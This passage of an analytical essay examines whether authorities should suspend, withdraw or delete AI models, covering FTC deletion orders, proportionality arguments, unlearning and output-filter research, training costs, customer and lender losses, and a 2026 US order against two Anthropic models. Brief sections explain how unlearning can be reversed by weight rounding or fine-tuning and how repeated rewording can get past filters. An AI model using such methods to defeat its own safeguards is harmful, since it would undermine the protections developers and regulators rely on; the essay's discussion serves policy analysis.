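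Weaver's premise can also support the case against removal. People who use a model every day would notice its disappearance at once and know whom to blame. A model's benefits are easy to overlook only before anyone has them, so fear of blame gives an official a better reason to block a new model than to withdraw a popular one. A serious accident changes this, because the harm is then as visible as the benefits. Unlawful data collection from several years ago changes it much less, because few voters would blame a regulator for leaving such a model in service. Officials can also protect themselves without removing a model, for example by ordering a fix or commissioning an outside review.

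Competitors may push for a model's removal, since they would gain its customers. They employ people who can test the model and explain its faults to the regulator, and their lobbying could offset some of the developer's. But a competitor that trained its own model in a similar way would be supporting a precedent that might later apply to itself.

Security agencies could press harder than a consumer regulator for a model to be destroyed or withdrawn. They may hold secret evidence of misuse and have more influence with the head of government, and protecting commercial users from inconvenience is not mainly their job. They are most likely to press when a model helps people attack computer networks or build weapons. Even then they may be divided, because the same abilities could be useful to them and withdrawing a domestic model could leave a foreign competitor ahead.

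### Orders that leave the weights intact

A regulator that would never order a model deleted can still credibly threaten to suspend or withdraw it. Much of the doubt about the threat assumes that the regulator would have to destroy something irreplaceable. If users lose $1 billion for each month without an equally good model, a two-week suspension costs them about $500 million. The regulator can end the suspension as soon as the developer fixes the problem or the evidence turns out to be wrong. It therefore needs less certainty to suspend a model than to delete one, because it could not undo a mistaken deletion.

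The developer may lose much more than two weeks of revenue. Some customers will switch to a competitor and stay there, and others will keep a second supplier from then on. Withdrawal is more severe because it has no fixed end, but the developer can still offer a corrected version later. In each case the regulator can put heavy pressure on the company without permanently depriving the public of the model.

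Temporary suspensions are more credible than orders to destroy or withdraw a model partly because they are less severe. A rich developer might treat a short suspension as an ordinary business expense, especially if its customers have signed long contracts. A longer suspension would put more pressure on the developer but also harm users more, and the regulator could then face the choice it had hoped to avoid, between imposing that harm and backing down. Developers that had seen several suspensions end quickly might also stop worrying about them.

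A temporary order is a particularly poor remedy for unlawful training data, because the developer keeps the weights and everything the model learned from the data. Wilf-Townsend notes that an existing model can also help a company train later ones. In such cases, the enforcers who favour deletion want the developer to lose the model itself.

### The enforcers' case for deletion over fines

The principle behind these orders is that a company should not profit from breaking the law. Wilf-Townsend quotes Slaughter's hope that companies would conclude from the Everalbum order that collecting data illegally to train AI was "not worth it". Levine said the FTC wanted remedies that would "reverse structural incentives" to collect and abuse data. A fine doesn't remove the incentive if the company earns more from the breach than it pays, and it lets the company keep earning from the breach.

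The standard example is the YouTube case, which the FTC and New York's attorney general settled for a combined $170 million. According to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Advocates who filed privacy complaint against Google/YouTube laud improvements*, YouTube reportedly earned $750 million a year from children's content, so the fine was less than three months of that revenue. Chopra said Google did not consider the terms significant enough to warn its investors. He also argued that what YouTube's recommendation algorithm had learned from children's data helped the company keep its lead over competitors that obeyed the law.

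Fortune's *A $170 Million Joke* (2019) reported that a critic had compared even Facebook's $5 billion fine that summer to a parking ticket. Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC order, and the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* on Facebook (2019) accused the company of having "flagrantly violated" it. In a later article, Chopra wrote that large companies had come to treat repeat offences as "the cost of doing business".

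Simons and Wilson rejected his account of the YouTube fine. They said the fine exceeded the gains the FTC could prove, because in court the agency would have had to show for each channel that Google knew it was aimed at children. They called the supposed gain from better recommendation algorithms "highly speculative", and pointed out that the law expressly allowed Google to analyse how people used children's content. They also preferred an immediate settlement to years of litigation that the agency might lose. The same caution could protect a frontier developer, because an agency that fears a long court case may settle for money even if removing the model would do the public little harm.

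Chopra's dissent in the YouTube case is also fairly weak support for deletion, because he called for a larger fine and did not ask the FTC to order deletion. He wanted the fine to be a multiple of Google's gains, as in 2012, when the FTC obtained $22.5 million from the company for estimated gains of $4 million. He also objected that no executive was held accountable and that the settlement's other terms did too little to change Google's business practices. An agency could in principle address all of these objections without deleting a model.

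Legal scholars have argued more directly for deletion. In *America’s Next “Stop Model!”*, Hutson and Winters argue that businesses causing algorithmic harm should have to delete significant parts of their AI work, including models. They expect this to discourage reckless data collection and make companies keep better track of what is in their datasets. Tiffany Li, a law professor who wants to make deletion a privacy right, accepts that it would make compliance more burdensome, but she thinks the greater risk would make companies more careful with data. These are predictions, and neither work measured how companies respond.

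Wilf-Townsend agrees that deletion can deter, but points out that a fine could deter equally well if it were so large that the company would rather delete the model than pay. He sees no reason to think that existing damages reach that level. A fine for past conduct also gives a company no reason to stop using a model that continues to cause harm. With deletion, the agency also doesn't have to put a dollar value on the harm or the gain, but this advantage depends on the unlawful data having produced most of the model's value, which is unlikely for a frontier model.

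The deterrent effect of deletion also depends on how likely the developer thinks it is. If a company sees a 5 percent chance of losing a model worth $10 billion, its expected loss is $500 million, and a $1 billion fine that it was sure to pay would worry it more. Deletion becomes the stronger deterrent only when the company puts the chance above 10 percent. After the YouTube, Facebook and Alexa cases, in which the FTC left the models in place, a large developer would have little reason to put the chance that high in an ordinary data case.

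## The view that deletion is usually the wrong remedy

Deleting an expensive model may be out of proportion to what the developer did wrong. Even a determined court would then refuse to order it, if it were sensible, so a refusal does not necessarily show that an authority lacks resolve. Several legal scholars think deletion is usually disproportionate for large models. If they are right, whether developers believe the threat of deletion matters less than whether courts have a better remedy.

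Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, has worked out this position in the most detail. He thinks the FTC's deletion orders so far were plausibly reasonable, but he objects to applying the same rule to a model trained on much of the internet.

### The share of a model's value that comes from unlawful data

Under the "no bad bytes" rule, the unlawful use of a single 500-word blog post could lead to the deletion of a language model. Wilf-Townsend uses Shakespeare to show how little one author contributes. The complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare's works would make up about 0.000009 percent of them. If using the plays had been unlawful, deleting GPT-4 would also destroy its ability to translate documents and write software, which depends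 little or not at all on the plays.

The rule also goes well beyond the legal principle behind the name "algorithmic disgorgement". Ordinary disgorgement takes the net profit attributable to a wrong, and the claimant has to offer evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit. Suppose a model has earned $5 billion in net profit and unlawful data account for 0.1 percent of its value. Disgorgement would take $5 million, while deletion would end all the model's future earnings.

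A judge should therefore begin by asking what the model is worth and roughly how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. Nobody could put a price on what John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributed to GPT-4, assuming OpenAI used it, but a judge could safely conclude that the contribution was small. Cambridge Analytica is at the other extreme, because it apparently gathered the Facebook data to build its targeting tools. Everalbum mixed its users' photos with public datasets, but competitors could get those too, so much of the commercial value probably came from the photos. Wilf-Townsend thinks that when most of a model's value comes from unlawful data, deletion is likely to be appropriate and the judge may not need to ask anything else.

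A small amount of data can account for much of a product's value. For example, a developer might train a general model lawfully and then fine-tune it (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) using medical records it had no right to use. The records could be a tiny fraction of all the training data and still be the reason hospitals buy the product. A court could then let the developer keep the general model but order it to delete the fine-tuned version.

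### Fault and hardship

Even when most of the value is lawful, Wilf-Townsend would allow deletion if the developer behaved badly enough. He points to the Alexa case, in which the FTC noted that Amazon had discovered many times over several years that it was failing to delete location information as customers had asked, and each time failed to correct the problem. Repeated, knowing violations could justify an order that would otherwise be excessive. A developer that bought a dataset after the seller assured it that the data was lawful has a much better defence, because sellers often describe their data inaccurately and no developer can trace the origin of every item in a collection of trillions of words.

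The judge would then compare the hardship to each side, as courts do when a building strays onto a neighbour's land. If the court lets the building stand, the builder in effect buys the strip of land at a price the court sets. New York's highest court did something similar in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), when it let a polluting plant keep running if it paid its neighbours. The law also often lets someone who mistakenly builds with another person's lumber keep the result and pay for the wood. By the same reasoning, an innocent developer would keep the model and pay for the data.

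The analogy gives developers limited protection because courts usually excuse the builder only when the hardships to the two sides are grossly unequal. Courts are much more willing to award improved property to its original owner if the improver knew it belonged to someone else. A surveyor can also measure where a building crosses the boundary, but a newspaper's articles do not occupy a separate part of a model that a court could value or remove.

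Wilf-Townsend says that deletion is especially disproportionate if the model was expensive to create. Taken literally, this counts a sunk cost as part of the harm of deletion. A model that cost $1 billion may be worth only $100 million once competitors have overtaken it, and its developer would then lose $100 million by deleting it.

An innocent developer can still lose the comparison of hardships. If a model reveals private facts about someone and no safeguard stops it, the harm will continue however much a replacement costs. The judge also has to consider third parties. Other businesses may rely on the model, or it may have scientific value, but it may also be violating the privacy of many people who never sued.

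Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, reaches a similar conclusion in discussing the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI. She thinks complete destruction would in most cases "exceed the taint", because a model's lawful and unlawful learning are probably mixed together. She argues that any erasure should be causally linked to the unlawful material. A court that went further to punish the developer would, in her view, have to provide the procedural protections of criminal law. She also notes that publishers have offered to license their work, which makes it harder for them to argue that money cannot repair the harm. But she would keep destruction available for developers that keep testing the limits because they expect weak remedies.

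### Hold-up in private suits

A person with a small claim can sometimes extract a large payment by threatening to block something valuable, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose a writer has a claim worth $10,000 and a 1 percent chance of winning an order to delete a $10 billion model. The developer's expected loss from deletion is $100 million, so it could rationally pay the writer thousands of times what the claim is worth. Wilf-Townsend compares this to a tax on the developer's continued existence. The prospect of such payments would also encourage weak claims, and a private plaintiff has little reason to care if the risk of deletion discourages companies from building useful models.

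Hold-up gets worse as the threat of deletion becomes more credible, because the writer in this example has leverage only if the developer thinks a court might order it. That belief makes developers careful with data, but it also makes them vulnerable to claims that have little to do with the harm they caused. If judges consistently refused deletion in minor cases, most of this leverage would disappear, while a developer that built its model mainly from unlawful data would still have reason to worry.

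Public enforcers can also end up with money instead of deletion. Texas asked for the destruction of algorithms when it sued Meta over biometric data, but Roberts reports that the case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement that did not include destruction. The settlement does not show whether the request increased the amount Meta paid.

### Filters, unlearning and compulsory licences

American courts are supposed to order no more than is necessary to cure the harm, so a judge should consider narrower orders before deletion. The judge could order the developer to fine-tune the model until it stops producing the offending material, which costs far less than training a new one. The judge could also require an output filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Both remedies can deal with the most common ways of getting a model to reproduce a protected article,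 but neither is fully reliable, especially against users determined to get around it, and both can make the model less useful for other purposes. Wilf-Townsend accepts that judges might have to tolerate imperfect compliance and improve their orders as they learn.

Unlearning is more ambitious because it is meant to remove the data's influence from the weights themselves. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods for making models with 7 billion weights forget news articles or Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' recall of the texts. But with all except one, it was still possible to find out a good deal about which texts had been in the training data, and the methods often made the models worse at other tasks.

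Later tests showed that unlearning had often suppressed the material rather than removed it. Developers commonly round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general usefulness, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83 percent once their weights were rounded. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods.

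These were small models by frontier standards, and an outsider cannot round or fine-tune weights that a developer keeps on its own servers. Unlearning may therefore work better for a hosted model than for one whose weights are public, though the developer could still reverse it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more robust method, which suppresses an ability in one model and then trains a partly scrambled copy to imitate the result. In small-scale tests, the new model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch without the data, but it needed 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. At that ratio, an order for thorough unlearning would cost a frontier developer almost as much as an order to retrain from scratch.

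A court could also impose a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays the owner whenever the model produces something close enough to a protected work. The court would have to decide how similar a text must be to qualify. One that is 90 percent identical might, but one that is 80 percent identical is a less clear case, and someone would have to detect these texts reliably. A licence spares the judge from having to choose the technical solution. If the fee is higher than ordinary compensation, the developer has a reason to find the cheapest way of producing fewer copies. A licence is much less suitable for private information, since the person concerned may not want the model to reveal it at any price.

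Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust Enrichment as a Remedy for AI's Unauthorised Use of Protected Data*, propose recovering the benefit a developer unjustly obtained, with less emphasis on proving wrongdoing. They see this as a way to reconcile the interests of data owners and developers. This remedy would leave the model in service, but a court would still have to work out how much of the benefit came from the data.

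### Objections to a narrower approach

In a review for Jotwell (2025), an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Margot Kaminski objects that Wilf-Townsend's test would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion is meant to avoid. Each side could hire experts to argue over how much the unlawful data contributed. Wilf-Townsend replies that a rough estimate is often enough, which is convincing for a single novel but less so for a large library of pirated books or a newspaper's entire archive. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss training-data attribution, a set of methods for estimating how particular data affected a model. If these methods became reliable enough for court, Kaminski's objection would be much weaker. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion may sometimes be preferable simply because it is easier to administer.

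Narrower orders may also leave part of the wrong unremedied. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unlearning and filters cannot cure unlawful training, even if the treated model gives exactly the same range of answers as one retrained without the data. The developer still copied the works unlawfully, they argue, just as a thief who returns stolen property has still committed theft. They add that the weights may also count as an unlawful copy, and that courts may in some cases have to impose remedies on the model itself to strip the developer of its gains.

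This is a good reply to a developer that claims unlearning makes it innocent, but a weaker argument for deletion. A court can find that a developer broke the law and still choose a mild remedy, and Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that later fixes may reduce damages. In their ideal case, the model's future answers would be no better than if the developer had never used the data. The developer would mainly keep its past profits and a head start over competitors, and a court could make it pay for those. Real filters fall short of this ideal because they hide certain outputs while the model still uses what it learned from the data in its other answers.

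The most serious objection for frontier AI is that the test favours the largest models. Adding more training data reduces each claimant's share of the model's value, and a higher retraining cost increases the hardship that the developer can plead. Wilf-Townsend concedes that the balance seems to favour the owner of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars over someone who wrote a few of the online posts in its training data. He suggests that such writers sue together. If 100,000 writers each supplied 0.0005 percent of a model's value, and their shares could be added up, they would account for half of it, which could justify an order that none of them could have won alone.

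Considering fault also limits this advantage, because a developer that knew its data were unlawful cannot rely on the leniency courts show to innocent builders. But an innocent or careless developer would still do better in court with a large, expensive model than with a small one. The test therefore gives some legal support to the idea that a model can become too big to delete, at least when the offence concerns a small part of its training data.

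### Models that are dangerous in themselves

Wilf-Townsend's test starts from unlawful data, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer used the data lawfully. Christina Lee's article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* separates harm from making a model from harm from using it. According to the Jotwell review, Lee argues that the FTC has been using two similar-looking remedies based on different principles. Deletion is meant to take away a company's gain from training on unlawful data. But if the use of a model injures people, as in the Rite Aid case, deletion is closer to a product recall, which protects the public whether or not the manufacturer was at fault.

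Recalls range from warning labels and minor repairs to ending production and refunding customers. Lee sees this range as a way to protect people without giving up a useful product unnecessarily. She also points out that many companies build products on models they did not make. If one of them fine-tunes a general model badly, deleting the general model would hurt all the others and might barely affect the company responsible. She would still accept deletion for an egregious offence or a great potential harm, but thinks many cases will not qualify.

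Only parts of the argument against deletion apply to a dangerous model. How much of the model's value came from unlawful data is irrelevant if none of the data were unlawful, and a careful developer's model may be as dangerous as a reckless one's. The comparison of hardships still applies, but it can favour removal, because the people at risk may include millions who have never used the model. Narrower orders are also still worth considering, although the danger may be hard to separate from what makes the model valuable. For instance, security companies may pay for the same skill at finding software flaws that attackers want.

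A partial fix that would be adequate for copyright may be unacceptable when a model could help someone build a weapon. If a filter fails once in a thousand attempts, a newspaper could accept payment for the occasional article that gets through. But someone seeking help with a weapon could try a thousand different wordings. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, that person would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer, and one might be enough.

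Retraining can offer better protection than modifying an existing model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text about biological threats. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, over ten times more than with existing methods applied after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request. This result supports replacing a dangerous model with one trained on safer data, which means a frontier developer must pay for training again.

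A developer can replace a model without immediately destroying the old one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies two legal instruments against a capability that already exists, destroying the model and prohibiting its use. The Rite Aid order combined them, banning the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years and requiring deletion. If a frontier model exists only on its developer's servers, withdrawing it everywhere protects the public from ordinary misuse just as well as deletion would, and the developer can still study the fault. Deletion also protects against theft, secret internal use and a later decision to bring the model back. But outsiders cannot easily confirm deletion, as *The Law of Stop* points out, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise.

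## How much is lost when a frontier model is removed

A developer that had to replace a dangerous or unlawfully trained model would probably pay hundreds of millions of dollars for the new training run. Figures in the billions usually describe a company's total spending on computing, most of which it would not have to repeat. Neither amount measures what the public would lose without the model.

| Amount | What it covers | Does removing the model cause this loss? |
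|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Computing for the single run that produced the model | No, the developer has already paid |
| Total research spending | Staff, experiments, failed runs and unreleased models as well | No, the developer has already paid |
| Replacement cost | Money and time to build an equally good model now | Only if someone has to build one |
| Developer's future revenue | What customers would have paid for the model | Yes, though competitors gain part of it |
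| Losses to customers and others | Worse service, switching, interrupted work, unpaid loans | Yes |

Adding all five together would count some losses twice. For instance, a developer pays for research in the hope of future revenue, so the research cost and the lost revenue overlap.

### The cost of a final training run

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) multiplied the hours the chips ran by the value the chips lost per hour, then added networking and energy costs. They also priced the same hours at cloud rental rates, which gave results about twice as high on average. The estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra use rental rates, so they probably overstate what a developer with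 its own chips would pay.

By the first method, the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Growth since then appears to have been somewhat slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. At 2.4 times a year, costs would have risen about eighteenfold since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The forecast could still come true in 2027. Epoch's database covers only some models, so it would miss a billion-dollar run that a developer kept quiet.

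Another method starts from the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that a chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They put utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves) at 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. The extremes of their ranges give $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, uses chips less efficiently, so a run with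 a lot of it would cost more. Denain and Wu chose these values for the chips that two Chinese developers use, so the estimates are only a rough guide to costs at American companies.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of these models set performance records. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. Cost estimates based on those figures would also be too high. The disclosure fits an earlier statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of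 millions of dollars".

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, and noted that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. With the middle values above, those would cost about $670 million and $3.4 billion, and less on newer chips. A final run costing billions is therefore plausible in 2027, but there is no public evidence that any released model has had one.

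### Where the billions go

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of all the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data (text that other models generate), basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research spending before going public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These figures cover only computing, but Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of four earlier models, including GPT-4.

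Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the company's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, a figure that Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

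Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests, and the research part supports many models at once, so Anthropic's $10 billion is more than the cost of any single model. An order against one model would also leave most of the research intact, because the developer's staff would still know which experiments had worked.

### Why replacement gets cheaper while spending rises

Better training methods and data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that the estimates are extremely uncertain. A year after a model was trained for $300 million, a developer could match it for about $100 million if the requirement fell threefold, or $30 million if it fell tenfold. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

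Developers use these savings to train more capable models and serve more customers, so total spending rises even as each unit of ability gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, the tendency for total use of a resource to rise when it is used more efficiently. A regulator that looked only at the industry's rising spending could easily conclude that models were becoming harder to replace, even though a model of fixed ability was becoming easier to replace.

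The developer may not have to repeat the whole training run either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests. Faisal reported the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Later training evidently added a great deal of ability to similar pretrained models. A developer could keep the pretrained model and redo only the later training if the fault arose there, but would have to start from the beginning if the fault was unlawful pretraining data.

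Competitors may also rebuild a model's abilities for much less than the original developer spent. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn which ideas work and skip many experiments. If so, final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending, as they do at MiniMax. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models, so this evidence is weak. The original developer is even better placed to rebuild the model, since it already has the code and experimental results.

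Time could be a bigger problem than money. On 100,000 chips, the 112 million chip-hours in the example above would take about 47 days, and the developer would then need to train the model further and test its safety. It would also have to take the chips away from other work or rent more at short notice. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term computing, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). An order that also covered synthetic data or other models derived from the deleted one would add to the cost and the delay.

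### Revenue and the short life of a flagship

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The revenue figure covers the whole company, so it is an upper limit on what any one Claude model brought in. A company that lost a model would also keep some of that model's customers by moving them to its other models.

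Lost revenue overstates the developer's loss, because an unused model costs nothing to run. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent. If it could cut all its costs in proportion, each dollar of lost revenue would reduce its profit by 15 cents. In practice the loss would be much larger, since the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It would have to pay for that capacity even without the model, unless it could rent the capacity out or use it for another model.

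Removing a frontier model probably forfeits months of sales rather than many years' worth. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so each flagship had a successor in a little over a year. Anthropic has moved faster, going from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in about a year with several versions in between. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Anthropic also said in its filing, as Nolan reported, that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

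An old model can stay in use well after it stops being the best. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in ChatGPT until April 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o came out, and offered it to software developers for longer. A hospital or bank that has tested its product on one version may not want to switch soon. But AI companies routinely retire models, and customers usually have time to prepare. An order that took effect overnight would disrupt customers more than a planned retirement of the same model.

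### How easily customers can leave

There is little direct evidence on switching between models. Many application developers keep backups with other providers, so they should be able to redirect requests fairly quickly. Checking that the new model works equally well takes longer, especially if the product depends on specific behavior of the old one.

Users' attachment to a model can matter even when its replacement is more capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many had complained. Those users had a newer model from the same company at the same price, but some still considered themselves worse off.

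Business customers have been willing to take on a new supplier. Anthropic's revenue run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI, whose run rate was just over $40 billion in August. But OpenAI's run rate had also tripled in a year, so most of Anthropic's growth must have come from new spending. That growth is therefore weak evidence of how fast a company could abandon a model it already depends on.

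Competitors might also lack the capacity to serve every displaced customer. If all of Anthropic's business had moved to OpenAI in August, OpenAI's sales would have had to grow more than two and a half times. But cloud companies could have rented OpenAI many of the chips that had been running Claude. The shortage would have been worst in the first weeks, while engineers moved the work across. Removing only one of several Claude models would have caused a much smaller shortage.

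### What lenders could lose

An order could also hurt people who have never used the model, because companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

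The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that this was about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), the Bank put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That total includes existing debt and promises such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, which the companies may have no trouble honouring, so it is not a forecast of losses.

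If investment in AI fell sharply, data centre owners that had borrowed against expected demand would earn less, and some might default. Their lenders would lose money and might lend less to other borrowers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that a sharp fall in share prices could lead to losses on this lending, because external finance, mostly debt, was expected to cover about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years.

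Removing one model would not normally cause such a fall, because the data centres could run other models and demand would mostly move to competitors. The danger is greater if the order leaves a developer unable to pay its suppliers. Anthropic's spending commitments are about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so its suppliers depend on its continued growth. Investors might also take an order against one company as a sign that others would follow. They can react to much less. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, gave a slowdown in Anthropic's sales as a likely reason for the falling shares of data centre companies such as CoreWeave, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars.

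### A tally for one model

In a hypothetical example, a model's final training run cost $300 million and its research cost $3 billion. Both amounts are sunk, so neither counts toward the loss from removing the model. The developer earns $600 million a month from the model, after subtracting the costs it would avoid by not running it.

If the developer has no previous version to offer, it loses the full $600 million a month. Competitors gain only $300 million a month because they have to rent expensive extra chips. Customers lose $300 million a month because other models suit them less well, plus a one-time $400 million from switching.

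If the developer can bring back the previous version, most customers stay. The developer then loses $150 million a month and competitors gain $50 million. Customers lose $100 million a month, plus a one-time $50 million to adjust their products.

The suspension lasts one month. After a withdrawal, the developer takes three months to correct the model and return it to the market. After deletion, it needs six months and $200 million to train an equally good model.

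| Order | Previous version available? | Customers lose | Developer loses | Competitors gain | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Yes | $150 million | $150 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Suspension | No | $700 million | $600 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Withdrawal | Yes | $350 million | $450 million | $150 million | $650 million |
| Withdrawal | No | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $900 million | $2.2 billion |
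| Deletion | Yes | $650 million | $1.1 billion | $300 million | $1.45 billion |
| Deletion | No | $2.2 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

The tally excludes the harm the order would prevent and any losses to lenders. Having a previous version reduces the net loss by about two-thirds or more under every order, so it matters more here than whether the model is withdrawn or deleted.

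At $200 million, retraining is less than 5 percent of the loss from deleting a model when no previous version is available. If retraining cost $2 billion, deletion with a previous version available would cost $3.25 billion, and retraining would be more than half of that. Expensive final runs would therefore increase the loss by the largest proportion when customers are otherwise well protected, such as by access to a previous version.

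A successor that is nearly ready would limit the loss. If the developer were going to release one in two months anyway, the losses from withdrawal and deletion would both end then, because nobody would need to retrain the old model. In either case, the loss would total $450 million if the developer could offer the previous version in the meantime and $1.6 billion if it could not.

The previous version and the successor reduce the loss only if the order does not cover them too. When a model is dangerous because of an ability that its predecessor lacked, the predecessor may be a safe substitute. A substitute is harder to find when the problem is unlawful training data, because developers often reuse data across versions, and a single order could then remove the model, its predecessor and its successor.

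## What has happened when frontier developers faced such orders

No authority has publicly ordered a developer to delete a frontier model, but the United States has forced one out of use for 18 days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new models made by Anthropic, and the company cut off every customer in response. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government intervention had previously led a developer to suspend general access to a model. The case is good evidence that a government will act against an expensive model when users have an alternative that is nearly as good, but much weaker evidence that it would act against a model that hospitals and banks have relied on for a year.

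### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme. Anthropic offered everyone else Fable 5, which uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen for hacking requests and passes the requests they block to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

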